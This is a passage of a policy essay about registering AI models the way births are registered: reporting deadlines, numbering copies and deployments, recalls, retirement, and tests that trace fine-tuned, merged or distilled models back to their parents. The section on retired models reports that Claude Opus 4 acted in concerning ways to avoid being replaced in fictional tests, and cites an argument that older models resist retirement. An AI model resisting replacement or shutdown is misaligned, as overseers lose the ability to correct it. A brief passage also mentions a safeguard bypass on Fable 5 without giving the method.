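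| Public release | People outside the company can use the model | Developer; failing that, the app store | Before release | Full certificate that customers can check |
| Release of weights | Anyone can download the file | Developer, plus a notice from the model host | Before upload; 48 hours afterwards for the notice | Certificate with the file's hash |
| Major update | New weights replace old ones in a system people use | Developer for the version; operator for each deployment that switches | Before the switch | New version number, linked to the old one |
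| Change of owner | A company sells the model | Seller and buyer | 14 days | Certificate with the buyer's name and the old number |
| New deployment | An operator puts a system into use for a new purpose | Operator; failing that, the cloud provider or payment firm | Before first use | Deployment number and credential |
| Serious incident | The operator learns of a death, serious injury or large loss involving the system | Operator; failing that, the developer, police or a hospital | 3 days | Case number |
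| Withdrawal | A developer or operator stops offering the model or system | The company that stops; failing that, its cloud provider | 14 days | Certificate of closure |

Most of these deadlines fall before the event. That would be impossible for births, because parents don't know the exact day in advance, but a bank knows when it will launch a new chatbot. The registrar can therefore issue the number before the launch, and the bank can show it to customers from the first day.

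A certificate can also give companies a reason to report. McKernon and colleagues would require anyone who uses a frontier model (one of the most capable) to check that its developer has registered it. They would also fine developers a percentage of annual turnover, but they expect the duty on users to do more to get models registered. That duty would make an unregistered model hard to sell, much as a child without a birth certificate may have trouble getting a passport. This incentive would not affect a company that keeps its model to itself, or a criminal.

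Operators may also avoid reporting incidents because doing so could lose them customers or lead to a lawsuit. Civil registration has a similar problem with accidents, suicides and killings. Global Health Advocacy Incubator notes that these deaths often go unreported where the law relies on families, and it puts police, coroners and medical examiners at the top of the list alongside hospitals. Police and hospitals could likewise report harm involving AI when the operator doesn't. The UN's warning about fines applies here too. A company that discovers an incident six months late should have to report it, but without facing a penalty so large that it would rather stay silent. The law could reserve heavy fines for companies that hide incidents.

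Withdrawals would probably be the least reliably reported event in the table. The twice-yearly check could solve much of this problem if an entry lapsed whenever its operator failed to confirm it. Sweden, by contrast, assumes that people are still in the country until it learns otherwise. Some operators would forget to confirm systems that were still running, just as the woman in the Swedish data left no trace for a year although she was probably still in the country. The registrar should therefore ask the operator about a lapsed entry before anybody switches the system off, especially if a hospital depends on it.

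### When is a model born?

The UN defines a live birth as one where the child breathes or shows any other sign of life after leaving its mother's body, however long the pregnancy lasted. A midwife can check this in seconds. AI models have no comparable moment. A register could record a model at the end of training, at first internal use or at public release, and this choice determines which models it can miss.

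A report at the end of training would reach the registrar earliest, and it would cover models that the developer keeps secret, stores for later or loses to a thief before anybody has used them. But training has no natural end. A developer may train a model on a large body of text, train it further to follow instructions, save many intermediate states and return to any of them later. If the law let developers decide when a model is finished, some could postpone the report indefinitely. The duty would also need a size threshold, because researchers and students train many small models that nobody else will use. A threshold based on computing power would miss a capable model made by merging two existing ones, because merging takes very little computation.

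First internal use is closer to the moment when harm becomes possible. A developer's staff may use a model for months before any customer sees it, and the model can already do damage if they let it write software or manage files. But outsiders have almost no way to observe first internal use. Testing also overlaps with work, since an engineer who asks a new model to fix a real bug is doing both. And a stored model that nobody uses would stay out of the register, even if somebody stole it.

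Public release is the easiest event to check, because customers, app stores and journalists notice it. McKernon and colleagues propose requiring registration at release, partly to keep the burden on developers small. But a company that used its most capable model only internally would never have to register it, and an investigator who traced an incident to that company would find no register entry for the model responsible.

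The register could combine these dates by requiring two reports, as New Zealand does. When a large training run ended, the cloud provider could send a notice and the developer could then declare the model. The run would count as finished when the chips stopped, whatever the developer called the result, so an outsider could tell when it had ended. Some entries might be for intermediate states, but these would do little harm. Developers would declare smaller models at first use, inside or outside the company, if the models had capabilities the law covered. The registrar would record the dates of training, internal use and release in the entry but keep them out of the model's number. Sweden includes birth dates in its personal numbers, which causes trouble when a correction changes somebody's number.

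### Who could play the hospital's part?

The best outside party to report a large training run is the cloud provider, the company that rents out the chips. It knows who rented them, how many and for how long, because it bills for them. It usually can't see what the customer trained, and a large scientific simulation might look similar from the outside, so its notice would only give the registrar a reason to ask what the chips were used for. A cloud provider is also less independent than a hospital reporting a birth, because it earns money from the developers it would report on, and some cloud companies develop models themselves. A developer with its own data centre has no outside witness, much like parents who have a baby at home. The registrar could ask the developer for supporting evidence, such as electricity records, just as Skatteverket asks those parents for a certificate.

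Model hosts are websites where developers publish weights for others to download. A host has the file itself, so it can compute the hash, compare it with the register and see which account uploaded the file. After the download, it cannot see where the copy runs. A host could also register a popular model of unknown origin from an anonymous account and leave the developer's name blank, just as the person or institution that takes custody of an abandoned baby reports the birth. The Global Health Advocacy Incubator recommends accepting birth reports even when a detail such as the father's name is missing, and an incomplete entry for a model would also be better than none.

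App stores have records of who publishes each app and when it changes, and they could refuse AI apps that lack a certificate. But many AI apps contain no model and send the user's question to a remote server, so the store would have to rely on the publisher to say which model answers. App stores would also miss services on the web and systems that companies use internally.

Payment firms know which businesses earn money from AI services and notice when the money stops, so they could flag a business that sells an AI service without a deployment number. Many countries similarly let health workers, such as vaccination nurses, register infants they meet during routine visits, and according to the UN Statistics Division this has raised registration rates. A payment firm could not tell which model a business uses, and it would not see free services.

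Reporting would cost money. If the invented country with 1 million deployments required two confirmations a year and each took ten minutes, its companies would spend about 333,000 hours on them, or roughly 200 full-time jobs. That would be manageable for a country, but a small shop with one chatbot might resent the work. Software could send most of the reports automatically, as it can in Swedish maternity care. Third parties would have costs too, but these would vary widely. A payment firm would first have to find out which of its customers sell AI, whereas cloud providers and model hosts already hold the facts they would report, so it would make sense to start with them.

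Confidentiality is the more serious objection. A notice from a cloud provider reveals that a company has trained a large model and how much computing it used, which competitors would like to know. Developers who feared a leak might rent chips in a country that doesn't require these notices, and the register would then miss models it was meant to cover. A short notice would reduce the risk, because the registrar needs the customer's name, the dates and the amount of computing, but no training data or weights. McKernon and colleagues also want the register to be confidential and secure. Payment records are more sensitive because they show what individuals buy. A payment firm should therefore do its own check of its business customers against the list of registered deployments, and report only the businesses it can't find there.

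### A model's first eighteen months

Suppose developer 3107, the company in the earlier example, trains a new model called Heron on rented chips. The registrar gives Heron the number 3107-25-01, where 25 identifies the model and 01 the version. Every owner and operator must confirm its own entries by 30 June and 31 December, and one report may cover several entries. The table lists every report due under the rules above.

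| Date | What happens | Reports due |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The training run ends | Cloud provider by 13 January; developer by 25 January |
| 8 February 2027 | The developer's staff start writing software with Heron | Developer, before they start |
| 3 May 2027 | The developer releases Heron to the public in its own chatbot, deployment 61007 | Developer, before the release |
| 14 June 2027 | A bank opens a chatbot based on Heron, deployment 61342 | Bank, before opening it |
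| 30 June 2027 | Half-yearly check | Developer and bank |
| 20 September 2027 | A retrained version, 3107-25-02, replaces the old one in both chatbots | Developer and bank, before the switch |
| 9 November 2027 | The bank learns that its chatbot has sent 300 customers' money to the wrong accounts | Bank by 12 November |
| 31 December 2027 | Half-yearly check | Developer and bank |
| 17 January 2028 | The developer publishes the weights of version 01 | Developer, before the upload; model host by 19 January |
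| 1 March 2028 | The developer sells Heron and its chatbot to company 5220 | Developer and company 5220 by 15 March |
| 5 June 2028 | Company 5220 stops offering version 02, and both chatbots close | Company 5220 and the bank by 19 June |
| 30 June 2028 | Half-yearly check | Company 5220, for version 01 |

This adds up to 19 reports. The developer sends eight, the bank six, company 5220 three, and the cloud provider and model host one each. After the sale, Heron keeps its number, which starts with 3107 and still shows who made it, and its entry lists company 5220 as the owner.

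Once a model becomes popular, most reports come from deployments. If 1,000 companies used Heron as the bank did, but without an incident, each would send five routine reports, for a total of 5,000. Everyone else combined would send 13, so deployment reports most need automation.

Version 01 stays in the register after June 2028 because people may still be running copies of it. A company that downloaded the weights in January and runs them on its own computers has to register its deployment like anyone else. But it rents no chips, needs no app store and may never charge a customer, so if it doesn't register, none of the four outside informants will notice.

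## What happens to a unique number when a model is copied?

Better reporting would not solve every problem with downloaded models like Heron. A population register gives each number to one person, who has only one body. When someone copies a model, the same number applies to two files, and nothing in either file shows which one the registrar meant.

Suppose developer 3107 makes another model, Plover, which the registrar numbers 3107-26-01. The developer runs Plover on its own servers and sells access to it. Two cloud firms have copies of the weights and rent the model to their customers. The developer has also published the weights on a website, and people have downloaded them 10,000 times.

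### Why nobody can tell the copies apart

To copy Plover, a computer reads the file and writes the same sequence of ones and zeros to another disk, leaving the original unchanged. The computer may log who opened the file, but the log is separate from the file, and whoever controls the computer can delete it. An inspector who compares two copies will find the same weights, the same hash and, under the same settings, the same answers. If the developer wrote a number into the Plover file, every copy would contain it, so the number couldn't distinguish copies the way a midwife can distinguish identical twins by putting a different bracelet on each.

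The developer could instead change a few weights slightly for each download, so that each of the 10,000 files had its own hidden mark. If one of the files turned up on a criminal's computer, the mark would show which download it came from. It would not show how many people had passed the file on, because every copy of a marked file has the same mark. Two downloaders could also compare their files, find the weights that differ and change them.

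The number of downloaded copies is unknown. It may be below 10,000, because people delete files, or much higher, because they share them. The number of copies the developer runs also changes with demand. Each group of chips that runs Plover needs the weights in its own memory, so a busy service loads the model many times and drops some copies when demand falls. The copies differ only in where they are and who controls them, so a unique number for anything narrower than the whole model has to refer to facts outside the file.

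### One number for all copies

The registrar could give Plover one number as a type and ignore the copies, just as a publisher gives all copies of an edition the same ISBN. Copying can't make this entry wrong, because the entry doesn't record how many copies there are.

Suppose Plover turns out to recommend dangerous doses of a heart drug. The registrar can find the developer in the entry and order a recall. The developer and the two cloud firms can then switch Plover off on their own servers.

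A recall like this began on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company disabled both for all customers, although it objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Customers did not have to install anything, because Anthropic made the correction on servers it controlled.

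The same case shows that authorities can use a type number to identify which model to stop, but not who is using it. The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

It also does little about the 10,000 downloads of Plover. The website can remove the file to prevent new downloads there, and the registrar can publish a warning. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out in *International AI Safety Report* that people can use and modify downloaded models without the developer's oversight or control. If a clinic missed the warning and harmed a patient, the entry for Plover would name the developer but not the clinic.

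### One number for each deployment

A register of deployments would name the clinic if the clinic had registered. Suppose the developer's customers have 600 deployments of Plover and the two cloud firms' customers have 200 each. Another 1,500 deployments use downloaded copies, and the operators of 900 of these have registered. The register then lists 1,900 of the 2,500 deployments.

The registrar could then make a recall narrower, stopping the deployments that give medical advice but not a chatbot that translates menus. If the developer released a corrected version, the registrar could tell each operator to switch and check the half-yearly confirmations to see who had not. An operator that kept using the faulty version after a notice would find it hard to deny responsibility.

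However, none of this would reach the 600 unregistered deployments. The other 8,500 downloads do not appear in the register either, because nobody has put them into use. Some of the people who downloaded these copies tried Plover once and deleted it, and others still have it on a disk. The registrar also can't be sure that a registered operator has stopped using a downloaded copy. If the clinic reports that it has deleted its file, an inspector can check the computers the clinic shows them, but not a copy on an employee's memory stick.

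Operators could also copy the deployment number. A credential is meant to prevent this, but it depends on a secret key, which is usually a file that can be copied too. The operator could keep the key in a tamper-resistant chip that signs messages without releasing the key. The credential would then be tied to one physical object, much as a personal number is tied to one body. But the signature would identify only the chip, and the operator could still connect a different model to it.

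Each entry should also name the company whose computers hold the copy, because that company can switch it off. For a rented model, this company is often not the operator. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page that lists when its models will become unavailable, distinguishes four platforms that Anthropic runs from two that Google and Amazon run. A clinic might use the same Claude model through any of the six and would be the operator in each case, but the registrar would have to contact Anthropic, Google or Amazon, depending on the platform, to stop the copy.

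### One number for whoever runs the model

The state could also number the people and companies that run models. This option is closest to a population register, because people and companies can't be copied like files, and most already have an official number.

Operator numbers work best for holding somebody responsible. The clinic would be accountable for harm whether it rented Plover or ran a downloaded copy, and whether it had one copy or fifty. If it repeatedly ignored warnings, the state could forbid it to run any model for medical advice, including future models.

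Operator numbers are much less useful for recalls and corrections. If the register didn't show which models each operator used, the registrar would have to send the warning about Plover to every operator in the country. The registrar also couldn't tell which of a hospital group's twelve chatbots had recommended the dose. An operator number also doesn't help if somebody downloads Plover under a false name and uses it for fraud. That person may well have a number in the population register, but the police can't connect it to the fraud.

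These numbers are more useful together. Investigators can use the type number to find the deployments that may have a fault, each deployment's entry to find its operator, and the operator's number to find somebody a court can summon. If a downloaded copy has no registered deployment, they can't use the numbers to trace it beyond its type.

### Withdrawal, deletion and disappearance

A model's end is less definite than a person's death. A developer can stop offering a model without deleting the weights, or delete its own copy of the weights while other people still have theirs.

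Withdrawal is fairly easy to certify. Anthropic calls a model "deprecated" when it still works but has a planned end date, and "retired" when requests to it fail. An inspector could confirm that a model has been withdrawn by sending a request on every platform that offered it and receiving an error each time. Checking one platform would not be enough, because Google and Amazon set their own retirement dates for the copies they manage. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was due to retire on Anthropic's own platforms on 30 November 2026, but that date did not apply to the copies managed by Google and Amazon.

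A developer's deletion of its own file is harder to certify. An auditor could list the disks and backups that hold Plover, watch staff erase or destroy them, and sign a certificate. This would prove that the listed copies were gone, but it would not rule out a forgotten backup. The two cloud firms would need separate certificates.

Nobody can certify that every copy has disappeared, because that would require searching every disk in the world. Several years without a trace may show that a person has left Sweden, but a copy of a model can sit unused on a disk for ten years and run the next day.

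Once a model is published, it is unlikely that every copy will ever be deleted. Suppose the developer asks all 10,000 people who downloaded Plover to delete it, and each independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of doing so. On average, ten copies will remain. The chance that none remain is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. Even if each person had a 99.99 per cent chance of deleting it, there would be only a 37 per cent chance that all copies were gone. Both figures assume that nobody has shared the file.

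The registrar should therefore record the dates of withdrawal and deletion separately, and never treat the model as dead. Sweden sometimes reused a person's number after their death, but the registrar should never reuse Plover's, because a copy could come back into use long after the developer had closed down.

### What developers do with retired models

Developers withdraw models often. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, November 30 to December 11* (2026) covers less than two weeks and includes shutdown dates for OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 as well as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Customers also switch to newer models quickly. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from apps to many different models. Cawley (2026) reports in *Teams are moving to new models* that models there have a half-life of about six weeks and that most traffic goes to models less than two months old. A court case about a harmful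 answer could easily last longer than the model stays on sale.

A model can usually be withdrawn without being deleted. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had publicly released, and of any model with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons include that some users prefer particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and models might conceivably have interests of their own. Another is that Claude Opus 4, in fictional tests, behaved in concerning ways to avoid being replaced when it had no other option. Anthropic still retires models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to their number. It interviews each model before retirement and keeps the answers.

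The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025) that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Others want more, including Starlight, who argues in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), written for the research group Anima Labs, that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their retirement and that retiring them anyway could harm the alignment of later ones.

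Anthropic has since gone further for Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026, but announced that February, in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, that paying users could still choose it in the company's chatbot and developers could request access. Anthropic did not promise this for every model, although it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. A register that defined "retired" as "no longer in use" would therefore be wrong about Opus 3.

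Preservation could help investigators, because they could run the version that gave a harmful answer and try to reproduce the answer. It also leaves a file that somebody could steal or put back into service. Anthropic's promise to preserve weights lasts only as long as the company does, so the law would have to settle who may take over the weights if a developer goes bankrupt.

### How much use runs through companies that control their copies

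Uncontrolled copies might be less of a problem than they seem, because the companies that hold the leading closed models can stop every copy. The developers do not publish the weights, and nearly all use of these models runs through the developer and a few cloud firms. The registrar could send a recall to perhaps half a dozen companies, and the suspension of Fable 5 shows that such a recall can take effect within hours.

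How far this argument applies depends on how much AI use involves closed models. Two gateways publish figures on this as shares of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports figures from Databricks, whose gateway serves thousands of enterprises. Vercel's figures come from its own *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), Vaughan-Nichols's *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (2026), and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026).

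| Gateway | Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Closed share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | July | 7.3% | 92.7% | – |
| Databricks | November | 30.9% | 69.1% | – |
| Vercel | April | 11% | 89% | – |
| Vercel | June | 29% | 71% | Under 4% |
| Vercel | August | 56% | 44% | 14% |
| Vercel | October (date of report) | Over 70% | Under 30% | – |

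Closed models still handle most tokens at Databricks. They no longer do at Vercel, but they earn most of the money there because they cost much more per token. Neither gateway represents the whole market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise" and has not seen large cloud firms such as Amazon and Microsoft break down their usage by type of model. Closed models probably still account for most use overall, but their share seems to be falling quickly.

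A gateway sends most open-weight requests to a company that hosts the model, so these percentages do not show how much use is beyond control. Fireworks, one of these hosts, told its customers in autumn 2026 that it was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customised models alone. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* puts the total for OpenRouter, another large gateway, at 210 trillion tokens in a week that November, or 30 trillion a day. A host can switch off Plover just as the two cloud firms can, so a registrar could reach much of the open-weight use as well.

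The figures don't include copies that people run on their own computers, because those copies don't pass through a gateway. They may account for a small share of all tokens but a large share of deliberate misuse, since somebody planning a crime has good reason to avoid a company that can monitor its users and cut them off.

Governments could try to prevent this by banning the release of weights, but the United States recently considered and rejected a ban, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nvidia, Meta and Microsoft were among 25 companies that signed a letter defending open releases in July 2026, and that OpenAI and Google joined within days. Mozilla cites an estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. If that gap persists, a registrar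 that recalls a dangerous closed model may have only a few months before people can download an open model with similar abilities.

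## Can a register follow models that are retrained, merged or distilled?

People who download an open-weight model often change it before using it. If a hospital trains its copy of Plover further on medical notes, its hash no longer matches the one in the register, and the new file need not mention Plover. The registrar would still need to know where the hospital's model came from, because a dangerous fault in Plover may have passed to every model made from it.

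### One parent, several parents or none

A population register can record descent by linking each child to two parents. An AI model can have one parent or many, and can also learn its behaviour from another model without inheriting any of its weights.

A fine-tuned model has one parent. If developers only fine-tuned, every model family would form a tree, and one "parent" field in each entry would be enough.

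A merged model has several. The basic formula for merging is a weighted sum of the parents' weights:

new weights = α₁ × (weights of parent 1) + α₂ × (weights of parent 2) + …

The shares α₁, α₂ and so on normally add up to 1. The parents must have matching sets of weights. They are usually fine-tuned versions of the same base model (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). Common merging methods use this formula or come close to it.

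Suppose a hospital group has fine-tuned Plover on medical notes to make Knot, and a translation firm has fine-tuned it on Spanish text to make Teal. Another company merges them into Merlin, taking 75 per cent from Knot and 25 per cent from Teal. With only three weights per model, the calculation looks like this:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knot | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
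| Teal | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 × Knot | 0.60 | −0.15 | 0.375 |
| 0.25 × Teal | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.225 |
| Merlin | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.60 |

Merging doesn't require training a model, so a person with an ordinary computer can do it in minutes. A developer can also merge ten models at once, or merge models that are themselves merges.

In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a "teacher" model, collects its answers and trains a "student" model to give similar ones. The student may have a different size and architecture, and its weights may have started as random numbers. It can learn the teacher's skills and mistakes without copying any of the teacher's weights. Population registers have no equivalent of this link because they don't record who taught whom.

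Suppose a fourth company distils Merlin into a small model called Wren. The whole family then has five arrows, each pointing from an older model to one made from it:

| Arrow | Method | What the newer model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Plover → Knot | Fine-tuning | All of Plover's weights, slightly changed |
| Plover → Teal | Fine-tuning | All of Plover's weights, slightly changed |
| Knot → Merlin | Merging | 75 per cent of each weight |
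| Teal → Merlin | Merging | 25 per cent of each weight |
| Merlin → Wren | Distillation | Answers, but no weights |

Mathematicians call this a directed acyclic graph, directed because each arrow has a start and an end, and acyclic because the arrows never lead from a model back to itself. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) proposes drawing all public models this way and labelling each arrow with the data and settings used for that change.

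If Plover has a fault, the registrar can follow the arrows forward and warn the companies behind all four later models. If Merlin gives harmful answers, an investigator can follow the arrows back to Knot, Teal and Plover. A register with only one parent field would have to leave out Knot or Teal, and an error that came from the missing parent would be hard to explain. But the arrows only show where a fault could have gone. A fault in Teal might disappear or survive in Merlin, and somebody would have to test Merlin to find out.

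### What developers record on Hugging Face

The best evidence on real lineages comes from Hugging Face, the largest public host of AI models. Its model pages have an optional field where developers can name a model's parent and the method used to derive it, but nobody verifies what they enter.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) covers all 1.86 million models on the site at the time. It draws on these records and on model cards, the descriptions that developers write, and uses the parent fields to reconstruct families. One family began with IBM's Granite 3.1 and had 147 members in five generations. Of the IBM model's 18 direct descendants, 13 were quantized copies and five were fine-tuned. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own.

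Some lines of descent were much longer, reaching nearly 40 generations. To measure this, Laufer and colleagues counted only the first parent listed for each merged model. They left merges out of their main analysis because merges turn a tree into a more complicated graph. They expect that almost all the families could join into one if merging becomes more popular.

Most model lineages are short. Horwitz and colleagues examined 314,000 models and found that more than 96 per cent of the vision models were one step from the original model. Only 55 per cent of the language models were that close, and over 5 per cent were at least five steps away. Merging was also about 35 times more common among language models than vision models, so language models are harder to register.

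The records have large gaps. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30 per cent of models had a parent listed. Some of the others had none, because their developers trained them from scratch, but the records don't show which. Of 33,870 models listed as the source of others, 1,612 were no longer on the site, and 3,038 references were to one deleted image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. A register could prevent these broken references by keeping the entries of withdrawn models.

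The two studies give different figures for how many models have a model card. Laufer and colleagues found a card for 67 per cent of models, while Horwitz and colleagues put the share without one at more than half in one place and more than 60 per cent in another. The two teams collected their data at different times and may have counted nearly empty cards differently. The shortest card in Laufer and colleagues' data had 11 characters, so the existence of a card says little about how well a model is documented.

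Records also get worse from one generation to the next. A parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and the wording of about 30 per cent of the derived models' cards showed that software had written them. In 15 per cent of 320,065 recorded links, the child had a different licence from its parent, often a less restrictive one, and some of these changes may have broken the parent's terms. A registrar therefore could not assume that a condition attached to Plover, such as a ban on medical use, would still appear in Merlin's records.

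Searching the text of model cards helps only partly. In *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026), a simple program searched the cards of 2,055 derived models for model names, with the parent field removed, and found the right base model in 54.3 per cent of cases. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), 36 per cent of model producers and 22 per cent of users reported that they often could not trace a model back to its parent. Similar shares reported that the changes made in between became obscured. Sparse records also limit the "AI bill of materials", a proposed list of what went into a model, according to *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026).

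A law could make the parent field compulsory. Horwitz and colleagues believe that forcing developers to document their models is "doomed to fail", comparing it to software documentation, which everyone recommends but few people write. That view seems too pessimistic for a register that requires only the parents' numbers and the method, since the software that fine-tunes or merges a model could fill in both. But the law would do nothing for the millions of models already online, and some developers would lie, so the registrar would need a way to check entries.

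### Tests that compare weights

If the registrar has the model files, it can look for signs that one model's weights came from another's. Horwitz and colleagues tried to reconstruct three model families whose history they already knew. They took a small sample of each model's weights and measured the distance between every pair of models. Linking each model to its nearest neighbour caused mistakes, because two children of the same parent can be closer to each other than to the parent. They therefore added rules based on common patterns, such as that parents had earlier upload dates than their children in 99.73 per cent of recorded links, and that 99.41 per cent of quantized models had no descendants.

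With these rules, the method found the right parent for 79 per cent of the models in a Qwen family, 80 per cent in a Llama family and 85 per cent in a Stable Diffusion family. An earlier method got 33, 19 and 51 per cent right. This would be good enough to fill gaps provisionally, but about one link in five would be wrong. The method took the parents of merged models from their model cards where it could, so the results don't show that it can identify those parents by itself.

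Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, address the narrower question of whether two models started from separate random weights. Each layer of a model contains thousands of calculating units, whose order depends on the random starting weights. If two developers train models separately, there is no reason for unit 17 in one model to resemble unit 17 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units a little but keeps them in the same order.

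The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar available unit in the other, then checks whether the paired units are in the same positions. If a layer had ten units, all ten would line up by chance once in 3,628,800 attempts (10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1). Real layers have far more units, so the p-value, the probability that unrelated models would match at least this closely, can be extremely small.

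Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models of the same design, which made 210 pairs. They identified all 69 related pairs, including Meta's Llama 2 and Llemma, a mathematical model built from a descendant of Llama 2. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Llama 2.

The test cannot show which model came first. It would also count Knot and Teal as related, although neither descends from the other, so the registrar would need dates or other records to establish the line of descent. The test gives an exact p-value only for models of the same design, and someone can defeat it by deliberately disguising a file. Zhu and colleagues built a second version that works across designs and resists many disguises. It could show which layers of a larger Llama model Meta had used to make a smaller one. They proved the first version's error rate mathematically,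 but only experiments support the second version's reliability.

A test for merges has to find several parents and their shares. In the toy example, an examiner who suspects Knot and Teal can work out Knot's share from Merlin's first weight: (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (0.80 − 0.60) = 0.75. The second and third weights give the same answer, which would be very unlikely if Merlin had other parents. Bin Adil and Aamir do this with about 500,000 sampled weights of each type, looking for the shares that best fit those weights. Their program reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical model's 15-gigabyte file.

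Bin Adil and Aamir tried the program on Monarch-7B, a merged model whose maker had published the recipe. The true shares of its three parents were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the program estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the parents were so alike that it could not confirm a merge from this evidence. The examiner also has to supply a list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of another model off the list, the program spread the shares over more distant ancestors, which would have misled anyone who read them as a recipe.

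In a separate test of ancestry, the program made no errors on 13 models with known parents and 107 unrelated pairs. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if the true rate of false matches were almost 3 per cent, a test of 107 unrelated pairs would produce no false matches about one time in twenty. Hugging Face had 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, so a much lower rate could still lead to thousands of false accusations.

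In 2025, an anonymous group reported that a statistic computed from Huawei's Pangu Pro model had a correlation of 0.927 with the same statistic from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing that unrelated models usually scored between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that it had derived its model from Alibaba's. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that no neutral party could recompute the figures. A registrar with access to both models' files could do this.

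### Tests that only ask questions

Many companies offer a model as an online service and keep the weights secret. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this situation that needs no help from the developer beyond ordinary access to the service.

The examiner gives the same random, unfinished texts to the suspect model and its possible parent and notes the next token each one produces. The texts must be hard to predict, because almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be". The similarity score is the share of texts for which the two models give the same token. The examiner then calculates the suspect's score with each of a set of control models that are not its ancestors. The suspect counts as a descendant only if its score with the possible parent is significantly higher than its score with every control.

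Suppose a suspect agrees with Plover on 50 per cent of 3,000 texts and with the closest control on 33 per cent. If the suspect were equally similar to both, chance would typically cause a gap of about 1.3 percentage points, so a gap of 17 points is strong evidence of descent. If the scores were 36 and 34 per cent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 5.2 per cent of the time. That is above the usual limit of 5 per cent, so the test would not report descent. Comparisons with the other controls must meet stricter limits, which keeps the overall risk of a chance result at 5 per cent.

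Nikolić and colleagues tried this on more than 600 models. With 3,000 texts, 90 to 95 per cent of the parents the test identified were correct (its precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true parents (its recall). On the larger set of models, increasing the number of texts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56 to 77 per cent but lowered precision from 95 to 92 per cent, because the test began to detect similarities unrelated to descent.

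The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of control models. When Nikolić and colleagues used only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 per cent on one set of models and below 10 per cent on the other. Two medical models may give similar answers because both learned from medical texts, so a general chatbot is a poor control for them. The test can also miss a heavily retrained descendant, and Nikolić and colleagues did not try to catch people who deliberately hide a model's origin. None of their models had more than 4 billion weights, so we don't know how well the results apply to the largest commercial models.

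A registrar would often have no particular parent in mind and would want to search the whole register, which makes a false match more likely. If an examiner compares a suspect model with 50 unrelated ones and each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false match, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, found that older tests produced more false matches as the list of candidates grew.

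Their own test considers all the candidates together and can identify several ancestors. It measures how closely each candidate's answers resemble the suspect's, then repeatedly shuffles the scores to estimate how close the best candidate would be by chance. If the best candidate is actually closer than that, the test adds it to the list of ancestors and repeats the process with the remaining candidates. It stops when no remaining candidate is closer than chance would explain.

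Qiu and colleagues evaluated the test on 455 models with up to 3 billion weights. When a model had two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list the test returned included both 96 per cent of the time and had an average of 2.1 names. They set the risk of leaving out a true ancestor at 5 per cent, a limit that holds in theory only when the number of questions is very large. The list can still include models that aren't ancestors, so a registrar should treat a name as a reason to investigate. The evaluation used at most 100 candidates at a time, and too few models had three recorded ancestors to test longer lines of descent. A register might hold thousands of candidates and much longer lines.

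### Why distillation is hardest to detect

Tests based on weights can't detect distillation, even when nobody tries to hide it. Wren's weights started as random numbers, so Zhu and colleagues would classify Wren and Merlin as independent. Bin Adil and Aamir say that no method of this kind can detect distillation.

A test that compares answers is more likely to detect distillation, because a student model learns to answer like its teacher. But such a test could not easily distinguish distillation from other causes of similarity. Even if Wren's developer did not deliberately distil Merlin by training Wren on its answers, the two models might be similar because both developers used the same texts, or because Wren's training data included web pages that other people had written with Merlin.

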